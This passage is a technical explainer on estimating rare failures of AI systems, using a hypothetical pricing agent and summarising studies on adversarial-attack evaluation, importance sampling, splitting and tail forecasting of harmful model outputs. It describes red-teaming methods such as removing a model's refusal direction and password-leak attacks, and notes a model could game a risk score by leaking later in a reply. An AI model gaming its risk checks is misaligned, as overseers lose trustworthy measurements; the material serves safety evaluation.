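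Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by planting adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the classifier's answer. For each image, they keep the network's earlier layers and retrain only the last one, so that it puts the image and random points near it in one class and a few points at the edge of the permitted distance in another. Those edge points are adversarial examples, so a competent attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%, and compare it with the success rate of about as many random guesses to check that the task is not too easy.

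The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and gave the attack more steps, it found every planted example, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

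Two flawed evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack worked but the code gave it the wrong target. In the other, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Failing isn't conclusive either, since four of the improved attacks broke real defences and still failed the test.

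Researchers have continued to publish defences with the same problems. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of code in a defence called Sabre raised attack success to 100% on a standard set of colour images. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), 15 gradient attacks on a malware detector each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time even with no limit on the changes they could make, which is the last warning sign on Pintor and colleagues' list. A new attack designed for the detector's yes-or-no features succeeded 94.56% of the time.

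Most of the six warnings apply only to gradient attacks. Fuzzers and the search-based attacks that Nasr and colleagues used on language models need no gradients, but testers can plant a weakness for any kind of search to find. The pricing agent's developer could retrain the agent's last layer so that one sequence of trades wins more than 100 units, then compare how often the guided fuzzer and plain random testing find that sequence.

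### Overlap between searches

When two independent searches have found some exploits, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose two teams attack an early version of the pricing agent. One finds 12 exploits, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's exploits. If it also found a third of all exploits, its 10 imply a total of about 30:

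12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 18, so about 12 remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a software version, in which code reviewers find vulnerabilities but leave them unfixed to see whether the testing team also finds them.

With so few exploits, the estimate is imprecise. One more in common would lower it to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. The estimate is also usually too low, because some exploits are easier to find than others. Suppose the agent has 16 easy exploits and 100 hard ones, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each easy exploit and a 3% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 11, with about 4 in common, so the formula again gives about 30, although the true number is 116. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy exploits, so it reveals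 little about the number of hard ones.

*PROBE* (2026) shows how unequal these chances can be when AI systems look for bugs in code. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked which bugs other models found. Another model's chance of finding a bug was 5% if none of Luna's runs had found it and 87% if all nine had. If the bugs in each category had been equally easy to find, the chance would have stayed between 12% and 17%. Luna's runs also agreed with each other more than with a reference set of bugs from human maintainers, by a median factor of 6.3 across bug types. Two teams with similar AI tools could therefore find nearly the same exploits and wrongly conclude that few remain.

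The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because their findings will then overlap little. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing altogether, arguing that testers often cannot tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw and that the searches are not independent. The pricing agent's testers would have the same difficulty telling whether two similar sequences of trades are one exploit or two.

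*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between bugs, between testers, or both. These versions work better with more searches. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared them on software inspections, in which people read a document or program to find defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also reports underestimates, and proposes correcting them with a factor based on past experience. For two teams, it is safer to treat the 30 as a rough minimum, provided that they did not divide the work or count the same exploit twice.

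Capture-recapture doesn't work for the developer's own campaign, which found no exploits and so has no overlap with any other search. But another team's exploits can still test that campaign. If a second team found ten exploits in the version the developer reported as clean, the campaign's detection rate on them would be 0 out of 10, with a 95% upper bound of 26%. The trading firm should then give little weight to a clean result from the same campaign on the repaired agent.

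## Estimating failure rates too rare to sample directly

A campaign can only measure the failures that occur during it, even if it reliably detects planted exploits. To estimate a failure rate p with relative error r by direct sampling, a tester needs about 1/(p × r²) independent trials. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million trials, and measuring a rate of one in ten million takes about a billion.

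Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are established ways to reduce the number of samples needed. Both make failures more common in the test than they would be under direct sampling, then correct the estimate to account for this. Several research groups applied them to language models in 2026.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester replaces the test distribution P with an altered distribution Q that produces failures often, then takes four steps:

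1. Draw n trials from Q.
2. Give each trial a weight of P(x)/Q(x), its original probability divided by its altered one.
3. Score a trial at its weight if it failed, and at zero if it passed.
4. Average the n scores.

A failing input that Q produces 1,000 times as often as P does counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is correct on average. This works only if Q can produce every failing input that P can, and if the tester can calculate an input's probability under both P and Q.

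Suppose an earlier version of the pricing agent has a crash exploit, which works when the simulated price drops sharply at three particular moments. Each drop has a 1% chance of happening, so the exploit occurs in one episode in a million. The tester raises the chance of each drop to 46.4%, and all three now happen in about 10% of episodes. Each of those episodes has a weight of (0.01/0.464)³, or about 1 in 100,000. If 50 of 500 episodes fail, the estimate is

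50 × 0.00001 / 500 = 0.000001

which is the true rate. The number of failures varies by chance, and the relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 500)), or about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 56 million episodes to do as well.

The saving is this large because the tester knew which price drops to make more common. The ideal Q would produce only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trial would be enough to measure it. Building that distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, but testers can approach it with the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of trials, shift Q towards the inputs that caused failures, and repeat.

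Testers can also use importance sampling to estimate a failure rate after a guided search. The search's own trials depend on each other, but a tester can use its findings to design the sampling distribution Q, then fix Q and draw fresh trials from it.

### A failure mode that the altered distribution misses

Suppose the same agent also has a calm-market exploit, which works only if none of the three price drops happens. It occurs in 9 episodes in a million, bringing the agent's true exploit rate to 10 in a million. The tester has made price drops common and calm markets therefore rare, so this exploit now occurs in only 1.4 episodes in a million. A run of 500 episodes has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of including it, so the tester will almost certainly report a rate of one in a million, give or take 13%, instead of 10 in a million.

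The method is still statistically unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates over many campaigns. In about one campaign in 1,400, the calm-market exploit turns up with a weight of 6.3, and the estimate jumps to about 1.3%, more than 1,000 times too high. A tester who runs only one campaign doesn't benefit from this averaging.

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which for weighted trials is

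(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of trials. If one of 50 failures had a weight 100 times that of each of the others, the effective sample size of the failures would be 2.2, and the tester would know that the estimate rested mostly on one episode. In the pricing example, all 50 failing episodes have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50, the maximum. The tester could also check that the weights of all 500 episodes average about 1, as they should. They probably would, because the run includes many calm markets, though not the tiny fraction that contain the exploit. Neither check can detect a kind of failure that is missing from the sample.

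A better check is to repeat the estimate with a different altered distribution. If the two estimates differ by much more than their error bars, at least one has probably missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same exploit.

The tester can also run some ordinary episodes. At the estimated rate of one in a million, 500,000 episodes would produce an average of 0.5 exploits. At the true rate they would produce about five, with only a 0.7% chance of none. This would take little computation for the pricing agent, whose developer ran 10 million episodes. A run of this size would not reveal a missed exploit much rarer than one in 500,000.

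Many testers use a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share of the trials comes from the original distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. This reduces the overestimates but does not prevent them. The weight of the calm-market exploit falls from 6.3 to about 1.7, so one such episode in 500 would still give an estimate of about 0.35%, roughly 350 times too high. The mixture also hardly helps find the missing exploit, which would have only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 500 episodes.

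### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, doesn't require the tester to design an altered distribution. It needs a score that shows how close each trial came to failing, and treats a rare failure as the last of several less rare steps. If A₁ to A₆ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and A₆ is the failure, then

P(A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₆ given A₅)

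Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million.

For the pricing agent, the score could be the counterparty's gain. The tester runs 1,000 ordinary episodes, keeps the 100 with the highest gains, and sets the first threshold at the lowest of those 100 gains. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept episodes until there are 900 new ones, rejecting any change that takes an episode below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the episodes in their original proportions. The tester again keeps the top 100 and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 100 units, the gain that counts as an exploit.

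Six steps take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 episodes. If the episodes at each step were independent, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the final estimate would have a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million episodes to reach the same error. The real error is larger because altered episodes resemble the ones they came from. If this resemblance cut the effective number of episodes to a third at every step after the first, the final error would be about 38%.

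The developer could check the early steps against the existing campaign. The third threshold should be close to 12 units, since the agent lost more than that in one of every 1,000 episodes.

Splitting fails when the score doesn't rise on the way to a failure. If the 12-move exploit described earlier gained the counterparty nothing until the last move, an episode with 11 correct moves would look like any other, and the tester would probably discard it. Like importance sampling, splitting can also miss a second exploit. If none of the first 1,000 episodes is near the calm-market exploit, small changes to the best crash episodes may never lead to it.

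Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often language models run on for at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or get stuck repeating themselves. Small random changes are harder to define for text than for market data, so the team generated each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turned these numbers into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents tokens as lists of numbers, and the token nearest each point went into the prompt. Changing the random numbers slightly then changes the prompt slightly. The tester needs only the target model's responses.

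In their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and a tenth of the prompts at each stage passed that stage's threshold. Of the final set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The run used 3,700 prompts.

The figure is somewhat unreliable. The method assumes that a prompt always gets the same response. Eshra and colleagues ensured this for the ten open-weight models by always selecting the most likely next token, but they ran Claude and GPT-5.4 with the providers' default random sampling. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

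The choice of surrogate can affect the estimated rate as much as the choice of model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated rate of overlong responses was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.9% with a different surrogate. Eshra and colleagues present their rates as controlled comparisons, not as predictions for real users. They checked four configurations by direct sampling, and the average of five splitting runs fell inside the 95% interval for all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates those configurations cover.

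### Importance sampling for language models

Importance sampling suits language models because a model assigns a probability to every token it generates, so anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate how likely a given response is under both the original model and an altered version.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed query. Their altered distribution is a less safe version of the same model. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. A very unsafe version produces responses that the original almost never would, which makes the weights erratic, so they bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities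 or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the best combination with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the queries.

The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling across 313 harmful queries and five open-weight models. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses, for example 500 to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

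The evidence is weakest at those low rates. The brute-force reference used 10,000 responses per query. For a query with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that sample would contain one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded queries whose samples had no harmful responses. At that rate, the reference estimates for the remaining queries would average 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect method would appear to disagree with them. The comparison is much more convincing at rates of 1 in 1,000 and above.

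Some of their estimates are too low for anyone to check. For a query asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate of harmful responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. When another language model paraphrased the query, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. Even if the first figure is wrong by a large factor, a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for users who ask the same thing differently.

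The method could also miss a kind of harmful response. Angell and colleagues give an example that opens with a warning that the activity is illegal and then helps anyway. If an altered model tended to help immediately, it would rarely produce such responses, even if the original model usually failed this way.

While that work samples different responses to a fixed query, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, vary the query itself. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models. To filter out random slips, they had a model answer each version several times and took the majority answer. The remaining failures were highly concentrated. On a template about juggling balls, for example, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low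 reasoning setting involved the fraction 2/7.

The cross-entropy method learned to choose such values more often. The savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156, with most above 2. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the saving for the same model and template was only 6%, because random errors were spread over many inputs and left little pattern to learn.

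"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest nonzero rate that Kim and colleagues estimated was 17 in 100,000. For combinations of model and template that produced no failures, they report an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. They calculated the bound as though they had run a million independent trials, but the trials were votes resampled from stored answers to about 100,000 questions. Resampling adds no evidence about what the model would answer on a fresh run, so the bound is probably too low.

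For the non-zero rates, they had a reference of a billion resampled votes. They repeated each estimate 100 times and checked how often its 99% interval contained the reference value. They reported savings only for settings where it did so 98% to 100% of the time. That is a fair way to measure how efficient the method can be, but someone testing a new model would have no such reference and could not tell which settings to discard.

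Even so, Kim and colleagues show that the method can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, with 16 answers per vote, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a less safe model in another way. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. They create a series of intermediate models by blending the two models' scores for each possible next token. They then measure how often these models comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend among those that comply less than half the time to the original model.

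The logarithm of the compliance rate changes almost linearly with the original model's share of the blend. If compliance were 10% when the original model made up 70% of the blend and 1% at 80%, extending the line would give 0.1% at 90% and 0.01% for the original model itself.

The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled responses) applies to sorting prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that the model had refused in all of 100 attempts. They then tested how well each method separated prompts that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen prompt from the first group a higher estimate than one from the second. A method could overestimate every rate tenfold and still get a perfect score, so the result does not show that the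 estimated rates are accurate.

Their method also beat importance sampling on this test. However, they drew the importance samples directly from the version that does not refuse, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison may understate how well importance sampling can work.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. A second failure mode could break it. Suppose the model misreads a request and complies by accident once in 10,000 attempts, however much of the original model is in the blend. Nobody would notice this in blends that comply at least 1% of the time. If the line predicted a rate of one in a million for the original model, it would be about 100 times too low.

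### Guaranteed bounds

All the figures so far in this section are estimates. Their error bars reflect how much the observed trials varied, so they can be far too narrow if a failure mode never appeared in those trials. A guaranteed bound has to allow for failures that the tester has not seen.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for control systems. In one test, a car must brake in time to avoid hitting the car in front. Engineers can calculate a set of safe starting distances and speeds from a simple model, but the model may be too optimistic. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the set for braking at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3.

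They first explored the set with a statistical model that predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe starts lies, and drew a region around the predicted failures. They then took a share α of the final trials from that region and the rest from the original distribution. With this defensive mixture, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). After N trials, the failure rate is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

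m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where m is the average weighted score and V is its sample variance. The last term covers failures that the sample missed, so the bound holds even if the predicted failure region is in the wrong place.

For the earlier version of the pricing agent, with 500 episodes and α at one half, the formula gives a 95% bound of about 3.4%. The true rate is 10 in a million, so the bound is correct but far too loose to be useful.

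In the braking test, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. Running 100 times as many trials would make the gap about 100 times smaller, rather than 10 times smaller.

Targeted sampling has that advantage only when failures are fairly common. At 95% confidence and with α at one half, the last term alone is about 17/N. The rule of three gives 3/N for a direct test that finds no failures, so in that case the direct test gives the tighter bound. Even if the predicted region contained every failure and nothing else, targeted sampling would give a tighter bound only when a direct test of the same length would have found about 90 failures or more.

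*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes the same method for a general audience. A DNV researcher co-wrote the paper. The article reports that the method also gave tighter bounds than standard sampling in a second test, in which a simulated drone had to stay within a safe range of heights. It also notes that the method requires the simulator and the original distribution to match reality well enough.

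Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. The model gives the probability of every branch, so the true probability of harm is at least the total probability of the harmful branches found so far. A guided search decides which branches to explore. A poor search gives a lower total, but the bound still holds.

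The gap between the lower and upper bounds can remain wide. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was prompted for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle flagged any response containing one of three chemical names. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the proven lower bound on the failure rate was about 4 in 10 million. The upper bound, an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher, because the same budget allowed only about 70 complete responses. The lower bound proves that the model can fail on this prompt, but a buyer needs the upper bound to know that failures are rare.

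The six studies differ in what they produce and how they checked it:

| Study | Result | Brute-force check |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate | 10,000 responses per query |
| Kim and colleagues | Estimate with an approximate interval | A billion votes resampled from stored answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | Estimate | Direct sampling in four configurations |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Estimate, tested as a way to sort prompts | 100,000 responses per prompt |
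| Dietrich and colleagues | Guaranteed upper bound, at a chosen confidence | Comparison with the true rate in the braking test |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Guaranteed lower bound | None large enough to measure the true rate |

For the current pricing agent, the developer knows of no exploit and so has little idea which episodes to make more common. If an importance-sampling run also found none, the estimate and its error bar would both be zero, which would not show how rare exploits are. For a run of 10 million clean episodes, half of them targeted, the formula of Dietrich and colleagues would give an upper bound on the exploit rate of 17 in 10 million. The earlier rule for carrying a bound from one distribution to another gives 6 in 10 million, because no episode is more than twice as likely in the original distribution as in the mixture. Both bounds are looser than the 3 in 10 million that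 the developer could already claim if the original episodes were independent.

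## Bounding the size of the worst losses

A failure rate counts how often losses pass a fixed line, such as the pricing agent's limit of 100 units. The trading firm also has to set money aside, so it needs to know how large the losses could be. There are three common measures:

- A quantile is the loss that a stated share of episodes do not exceed. The developer reported a 99.9% quantile, or 99.9th percentile, of 12 units.
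- Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond a quantile. If the 10,000 episodes that lost more than 12 units lost 16.2 on average, the expected shortfall at the 99.9% level is 16.2.
- The maximum is the largest loss that could ever occur. The developer's largest recorded loss, 61 units, is only a lower bound on it.

The calculations below treat the 10 million episodes as independent, which favours the developer.

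### Bounds on a quantile

A tester can bound a quantile without knowing how losses are distributed. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, with a loss above the true 99.9th percentile counted as a failure. The probability that n independent trials contain no such loss is 0.999^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. The largest of 2,995 independent losses therefore exceeds the true 99.9th percentile with 95% confidence.

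The developer has far more data than that. About 10,000 of the 10 million losses should lie above the true 99.9th percentile. This count has a standard deviation of 100, so the 9,835th-largest loss is a 95% upper confidence bound on the percentile. That loss would be only slightly above 12 units, so sampling error hardly affects the reported figure.

The largest loss, 61 units, bounds a much more extreme quantile. With 95% confidence, at most 3 episodes in 10 million lose more than that, which for the firm would be about one every three days. This argument does not limit how much those episodes lose.

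### Why an average needs a ceiling

Suppose one episode in a billion cost the firm 100 billion units. This would add 100 units to the average loss per episode, but a campaign of 10 million episodes would have a 99% chance of missing it. Whatever upper bound a tester puts on the average, a loss that the campaign would probably miss could be large enough to push the average above it.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no statistical method avoids this. Chen (2023) sets out the argument in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Suppose a method produces intervals that contain the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. Mixing a tiny share of an extreme distribution into the original one can move the mean to any value while leaving almost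 every sample unchanged. The method's interval must therefore contain any given number, however large, at least 95% of the time. An upper bound with the same guarantee is infinite at least 95% of the time.

Expected shortfall is also an average, so the same problem applies to it. Chen notes that the result extends to the variance and the maximum. Quantiles don't have this problem because an episode that loses 100 billion units counts the same as one that loses 62.

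A known ceiling on losses makes a bound possible, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For the pricing agent, the ceiling might be the collateral it can lose in one episode. If n losses lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on their true mean of

sample mean + (b − a) × √(ln 20 / (2n))

If the ceiling is 1,000 units and 10,000 losses exceed 12, the second term is 988 × 0.0122, or 12.1, so the bound on expected shortfall is 28.3.

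*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's bound is often loose because it ignores how much the losses vary. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance and has the same form as Dietrich and colleagues' formula for weighted trials. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (2026) studies another method, which adds one imaginary loss at the ceiling, gives all the losses random weights that sum to one, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average. The table applies all three to the pricing agent, assuming that the losses above 12 have a variance of about 20.

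| Ceiling on one loss | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.3 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,255 | 877 | 316 |

All three bounds grow with the ceiling, so a firm that cannot name a ceiling has no bound. The record does not rule out that about 3 in 10,000 of the losses above 12 are at the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million units, those losses alone would add 300 to the expected shortfall.

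### Extreme value theory

The alternative to a ceiling is an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies very large values. One of its main methods starts with a high threshold u and looks only at exceedances, the amounts by which losses pass it. Under broad conditions, as the threshold rises, the exceedances come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

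P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rarer:

- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further step of the same size cuts the probability by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly and losses have no ceiling.
- If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

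Let q be the probability of passing the threshold. Solving the formula for the loss that an episode exceeds with probability p gives

loss = u + (σ/ξ) × [(q/p)^ξ − 1]

For the pricing agent, the threshold is 12 and q is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developer fits a scale of 4 and a shape of 0.05. The firm runs a billion episodes in 1,000 days, so it wants the loss that one episode in a billion exceeds, for which q/p is a million. The answer depends heavily on the shape:

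| Shape | One-in-a-billion loss | Average time between losses above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 80 | 60 years |
| 0.05 | 92 | 7.6 years |
| 0.07 | 105 | 1.7 years |

The developer cannot tell from the data which row is right. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the shape as approximately (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. With 10,000 exceedances this is about 0.01, so the 95% interval for the shape runs from 0.03 to 0.07. The limit of 100 units lies inside the resulting range of losses. Also allowing for error in the scale narrows the range slightly, because the two errors tend to offset each other, but 100 stays inside it.

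A campaign of 500,000 episodes would have only 500 exceedances. Even if it produced the same estimates, the range for the one-in-a-billion loss would be about 54 to 184.

Zhou shows that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the toxicity scores of one language model's responses had an estimated tail shape of 0.69. Adding noise to the model's input raised the estimate to 0.97, which looked like a much heavier tail. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Each pilot estimate relied on only 100 exceedances, yet both fits passed a standard test.

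The large shape estimates were an artefact. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but a positive shape implies no upper limit. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and used a higher threshold, the estimates for four models fell from between 0.9 and 1.2 to between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou proposes fixing the sample size and decision rules in advance, and checking that the estimated shape stays about the same at nearby thresholds. The pricing agent's developer could refit the losses above 20 units. If the first fit is right, the shape should again be about 0.05 and the scale about 4.4. But only about 1,500 episodes would exceed the higher threshold, so the check could miss a modest change in shape. The check also covers only losses that the campaign produced, and the firm is asking about losses so rare that a campaign 100 times as large would be expected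 to produce only one.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, applied extreme value theory to language models. A model that refuses a query once may still have some chance of giving a harmful response to it. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They aim to forecast the highest p among many deployment queries from a much smaller evaluation set.

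They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the forecast. For example, if one query in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the forecast is that one in 10,000 will score above 4. Using a straight line assumes that the shape ξ of the scores is zero. Under the same assumption for the pricing agent's losses, with the scale still at 4, the estimate of the one-in-a-billion loss would be 67 instead of 92.

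To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared each forecast with the actual highest value. The largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900.

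The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets helped, and forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

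Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, though the sampled probabilities were much larger. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

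Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plots. This is optimistic because the extrapolated line must stay straight over a range where nobody has checked it. They also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they do not test attackers who adapt.

Angell and colleagues later tried a much smaller extrapolation. They took 7,725 paraphrased harmful queries, estimated the risk for 30% of them, and used the results to predict how likely a high-risk query was among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

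Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the method of Jones and colleagues a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

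Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The ten highest scores vary by chance, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. A better formula cannot fix this third error if the model's scores on common inputs are poor predictors of its scores on rare ones.

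### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a larger simulated deployment set. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the parts of each training signal that would lower a risk score.

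They tested it on a game in which a language model must not reveal a password. The evaluation sets had 44 prompts and the deployment sets had 891, including a few especially effective attacks that the evaluation sets usually lacked. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by less than a factor of six.

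In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. With corrected forecasts, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training.

The results on real prompts are more modest. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier attempts with the main method had ruined the model's ordinary replies.

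Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model, using 8,064 longer replies from the original version and 8,064 from the trained version. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

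The method needs examples of the rare inputs during training, even if they are missing from later evaluation sets. The new tasks that Schwarzer and Niekum tested were all of kinds they had trained on. The pricing agent's developer could therefore make losses from known kinds of market more predictable, but would have no such assurance about an undiscovered kind of exploit.

Estimating rare failures directly, by importance sampling or by splitting as Eshra and colleagues do, lets testers observe the severe cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous. That is a good reason for caution with a physical robot or a model that can act on the internet, but a simulated pricing agent can lose any amount of money without harming anyone.

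### Where extrapolation fails

Large losses often have different causes. Suppose ordinary trading pushes the pricing agent's loss above 12 units once in 1,000 episodes, and the excess over 12 is exponential with scale 4. Suppose market crashes push the loss above 12 once in a million episodes, but the excess has scale 20. The 10 million episodes would then contain about 10,000 large ordinary losses and ten crash losses.

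A single curve fitted to all the losses would mostly describe ordinary trading, and would typically put the one-in-a-billion loss a little above 70. The true figure is 150, nearly all of it due to crashes, and the firm would see a loss above 100 about every 80 days. The record would contain little evidence of this, since its largest crash loss would usually be about 60 or 70 units, and a maximum of 61 is unremarkable. The developer could fit crashes separately, but ten losses are far too few to estimate the shape of their curve.

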